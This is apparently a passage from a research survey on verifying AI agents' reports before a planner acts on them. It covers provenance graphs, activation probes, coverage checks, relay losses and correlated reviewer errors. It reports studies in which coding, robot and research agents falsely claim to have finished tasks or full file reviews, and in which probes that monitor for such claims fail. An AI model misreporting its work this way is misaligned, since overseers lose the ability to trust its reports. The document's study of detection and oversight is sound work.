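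Kim and colleagues demonstrated the system on two coding-agent sessions. In one, the agent added a route-finding function to a software library, and the first version passed its tests. The agent then looked at how the library's other functions handle missing data, added a safeguard and another test, and ran the tests again. The agent mentioned one passing run in its final status, but a reviewer using the graph could tell which behaviour each run had covered.

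Copying the records is mechanical, but the model that groups and links them can make mistakes. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the graph as an aid to review and keep the original records available. They didn't measure how accurate the links are or whether they help reviewers find more errors, so a planner shouldn't accept a "supports" link as proof. *VeriGraph* (2026) describes a similar graph for data analysis that is built while the agent works and traces each final claim back to the raw data.

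A record can also be accurate without showing that the task was completed. The agents in *DevicesWorld* (2026) often checked only that a file existed or that a command had returned successfully, not what the file contained. Similarly, a robot can carry out every movement correctly and still not finish the task. In the robot tasks of *RUIBench* (2026), Claude Code claimed completion at the end of 82.1% of its failed attempts, and Codex did so in 70.9%. In one test, telling the agent which actions had failed reduced such claims only from 87.5% to 81.2% of failed attempts.

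It is better to check whether the requested result exists. When the system made this check in *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), the score for agents' final claims improved by an average of 0.28 across 144 matched pairs of runs. The improvement was 0.48 for a DeepSeek model and 0.35 for a Qwen model, but zero for a GPT model.

### Monitoring activations during the task

Anyone who can read a model's activations can also use a probe to look for signs of a false report. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, trained such a probe on 3,210 runs by agents using three small open-weight models. In 940 of the runs, the agent claimed or implied that it had completed a task it could not do as requested because a tool or source was missing or unusable. In the rest, the agent either admitted the failure or actually completed its task.

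The probe reads activations from the first step, the last step and a few steps just before the last. Its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.93, compared with at most 0.84 for language models that judged the same runs from the text. It caught 83% to 88% of the false reports, and 73% to 78% of its alarms were correct. Those figures come from data in which 29% of the reports were false. If 5% were false and the probe's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, only about 25% to 30% of its alarms would be correct.

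Xu and colleagues also used the probe to intervene. When the estimated risk exceeded 0.5, the system prompted the agent to review what it had actually obtained and, if necessary, revise its final report.

| Instructions | Qwen3-8B, no intervention | Qwen3-8B, with intervention | Gemma3-12B, no intervention | Gemma3-12B, with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't give up | 80.9% | 19.7% | 57.9% | 18.4% |
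| Neutral | 73.6% | 16.4% | 57.9% | 19.3% |
| Report limitations honestly | 33.1% | 9.8% | 37.7% | 14.0% |

The table gives the share of reports that were false. The intervention reduced that share by an average of 40.6 percentage points, and worked best with an instruction to be honest. But every task in this test was impossible as requested, so, as with the evidence contract, the results don't show how often the intervention would make an agent withdraw a true claim of success.

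The probe can also fail completely on unfamiliar work. When Xu and colleagues left web research out of the training data, its AUROC on web research was 0.50 for one model, no better than guessing. A few labelled examples of each kind raised it to 0.84. In another case, an agent had to find an ingredient in a presentation that contained only random text. It answered "Philosopher's Stone" without mentioning the problem, and the probe estimated the risk of a false report at 0.0004. A planner can use a high score as a reason to investigate, but a low score doesn't replace checking the records.

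### What a coverage check is worth

After comparing the claims with the records, the planner needs to estimate how many errors remain. The file reviews by Smyth and colleagues give figures for one common check, whether the agent opened every file. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 720 of 1,237 planted defects, while agents that opened every file missed 342 of 1,055. A planner that accepts all claims of a full review can't tell these groups apart, and together they missed 1,062 of 2,292 defects, or 46.3%.

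In the ship-or-hold example, shipping on a clean report earns 8 − 18*f* on average, where *f* is the false-clean rate. Shipping breaks even when *f* is 44.4%.

| What the planner knows about the review | Defects missed | Average payoff from shipping on "clean" |
|---|---|---|
| The agent claims it was complete | 46.3% | −0.3 |
| The agent claims it was complete, but records show unread files | 58.2% | −2.5 |
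| Records confirm that the agent touched every file | 32.4% | 2.2 |
| Records confirm that the agent read all the relevant lines | 16.8% | 5.0 |

A planner that acts on unchecked claims loses about 0.3 per case, so it would do better to hold everything. If it ships only when the records confirm coverage, it gains about 2.2 per confirmed case. Slightly more than half of the claims in these tests were false, so the gain averages about 1.0 over all claims. The check is worth making if it costs less than 1.0 per report, which is a tenth of what the planner earns by shipping sound code.

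The calculation counts each missed defect as a clean report. In practice, an agent that missed one defect might report another, and the planner would hold the code anyway. The calculation also assumes that every agent that touched all the files claimed a full review, that agents raise no false alarms, and that both groups review code with the same 20% chance of a defect.

The small loss from unchecked claims is less certain than the gain from confirmed ones. Chance alone could move the 46.3% by about two percentage points, enough to bring it below the break-even point. The 32.4% is well below that point.

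The last row of the table uses the miss rate for defects whose evidence the agent had read completely. A planner doesn't know in advance which lines are relevant, so to get close to that rate it would have to require the agent to read everything, which the agent did in only 19.3% of the runs.

### Reports that pass through several agents

A planner's estimate has to allow for every agent that rewrites the report on the way. If each of five agents independently passes on 95% of the facts it receives, and nobody recovers a lost fact, the planner gets

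*0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77*

or 77% of them. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of defective code, and the planner treats a lost warning as a clean report. Only 54% of defective code then reaches the planner with a warning, so the false-clean rate rises from 30% to 46%. The planner's average payoff falls from 2.6 to about −0.2, although the reviewer is no worse.

Some models lose much less than this. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, had models relay notes containing twelve facts and told each model to pass on everything. After six relays, a strong model preserved at least 97.3% of the facts in every format tested. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters preserved 61% to 82%, depending on the format. The strong model lost nothing when told to write ordinary prose, include every fact and copy names and numbers exactly.

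Zeng contrasts this with an earlier result in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages. The agents in that study had to transform the information, whereas Zeng's only had to copy it. A main agent that summarises a subagent's findings does something between copying and transforming.

Accurate copying also preserves mistakes. Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one halfway along the small model's chains, and the wrong name was still there three relays later in 83% to 100% of them. If a subagent falsely claims to have read every file, a main agent that copies accurately will pass on the false claim.

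Giving the planner access to the original records avoids both problems. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, found that a coordinator already making the best use of specialists' reports made better decisions when it could also read the source records. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes tests of six models in chains of eight agents, where each agent took over unfinished work from the last. All six models lost information at the handoffs, but most of the loss disappeared when an agent that could read the record wrote the handover note. Each report should therefore link to the files and logs behind its claims.

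### When a second opinion helps

Asking another model to review the work can reduce the remaining error, but the benefit depends on whether the reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each miss a share *f* of defective code, and the planner ships only if both call the code clean. If *φ* is the correlation between their misses, both miss a defect with probability

*f² + φf(1 − f)*

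With *f* at 32.4%, two independent reviewers would both miss 10.5% of defective code, and the planner would earn 6.1 on average. If they always missed the same defects, the planner would earn 2.2, the same as with one reviewer.

Language models' mistakes overlap a great deal. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared the answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The number of independent votes that a panel of *k* judges is worth is

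*k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)*

which gives 2.18 for the nine models. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. On one of the three datasets, the panel did about as well as its best member, and on the other two it did worse.

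Majority voting can also discard the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

A planner can still use disagreement as a reason to investigate. If code reviewers' misses had Kohli's correlation of 0.391, which nobody has established, about 19% of defective code would get past both reviewers. Shipping code only when both passed it would earn 4.6, still more than twice as much as relying on one reviewer. False alarms would reduce this gain.

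A different model is usually a better second reviewer than the same model asked again. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), errors on estimation questions correlated at 0.906 between two answers from the same model and at 0.591 between answers from different models. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between models that are accurate or come from the same developer, so two leading models may share more mistakes than a planner would expect from different models.

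Giving the second reviewer different evidence also helps. If one reviewer reads the code and another runs it on real traffic, they are less likely to miss the same defect. But if the first reviewer skips 85 files and leaves that out of its summary, a second reviewer that reads only the summary can't discover the omission.

### Acting, asking again or holding

The planner can act when its estimate of the remaining error is below the limit for the decision. If a check reveals a gap, the planner can ask for the missing work, such as by sending the agent back to read files that the records show as unread. In the worked example, this is worth up to 2.2 if the completed review is as accurate as those of agents that touched every file. Asking only "Are you sure?" is likely to produce the same mistake.

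Agents often stop before their work is done. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that handle patients' cases, 744 of 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished, while only 219 ran out of permitted actions. A third of the clear claims of completion were false. But the main reason agents didn't finish was that they hadn't found a way to reach the required result, and sending them back to work might not help.

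Checks differ greatly in the time and compute they take, so the planner should start with the least demanding ones. Comparing a list of files with a log needs no further model call. Xu and colleagues' probe took less than 0.2 milliseconds to score each step once it had the activations. A language-model judge took about one to three seconds per report, and used about 1,200 tokens to read the final answer or 5,000 to read the whole run. Human review costs far more, so the planner should save it for decisions where a mistake would have serious consequences or the automated checks disagree.

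Even a perfect log leaves some questions open. A log can show that an agent opened a file, but not that it understood what it read. It can't rule out kinds of defects in code that nobody tested for. Both a log and a confession may leave the agent's reasons unclear. A log doesn't cover events outside the recorded system, or the results of a plan that nobody has carried out.

In such cases, the planner can hold or try a smaller version of the action. If gains and losses shrink in proportion, the ship-or-hold planner would lose about 0.1 on average by releasing the software to 1% of users, but it would get a record of how the software behaves in real use. Such a trial is useful only if the planner could detect a failure.
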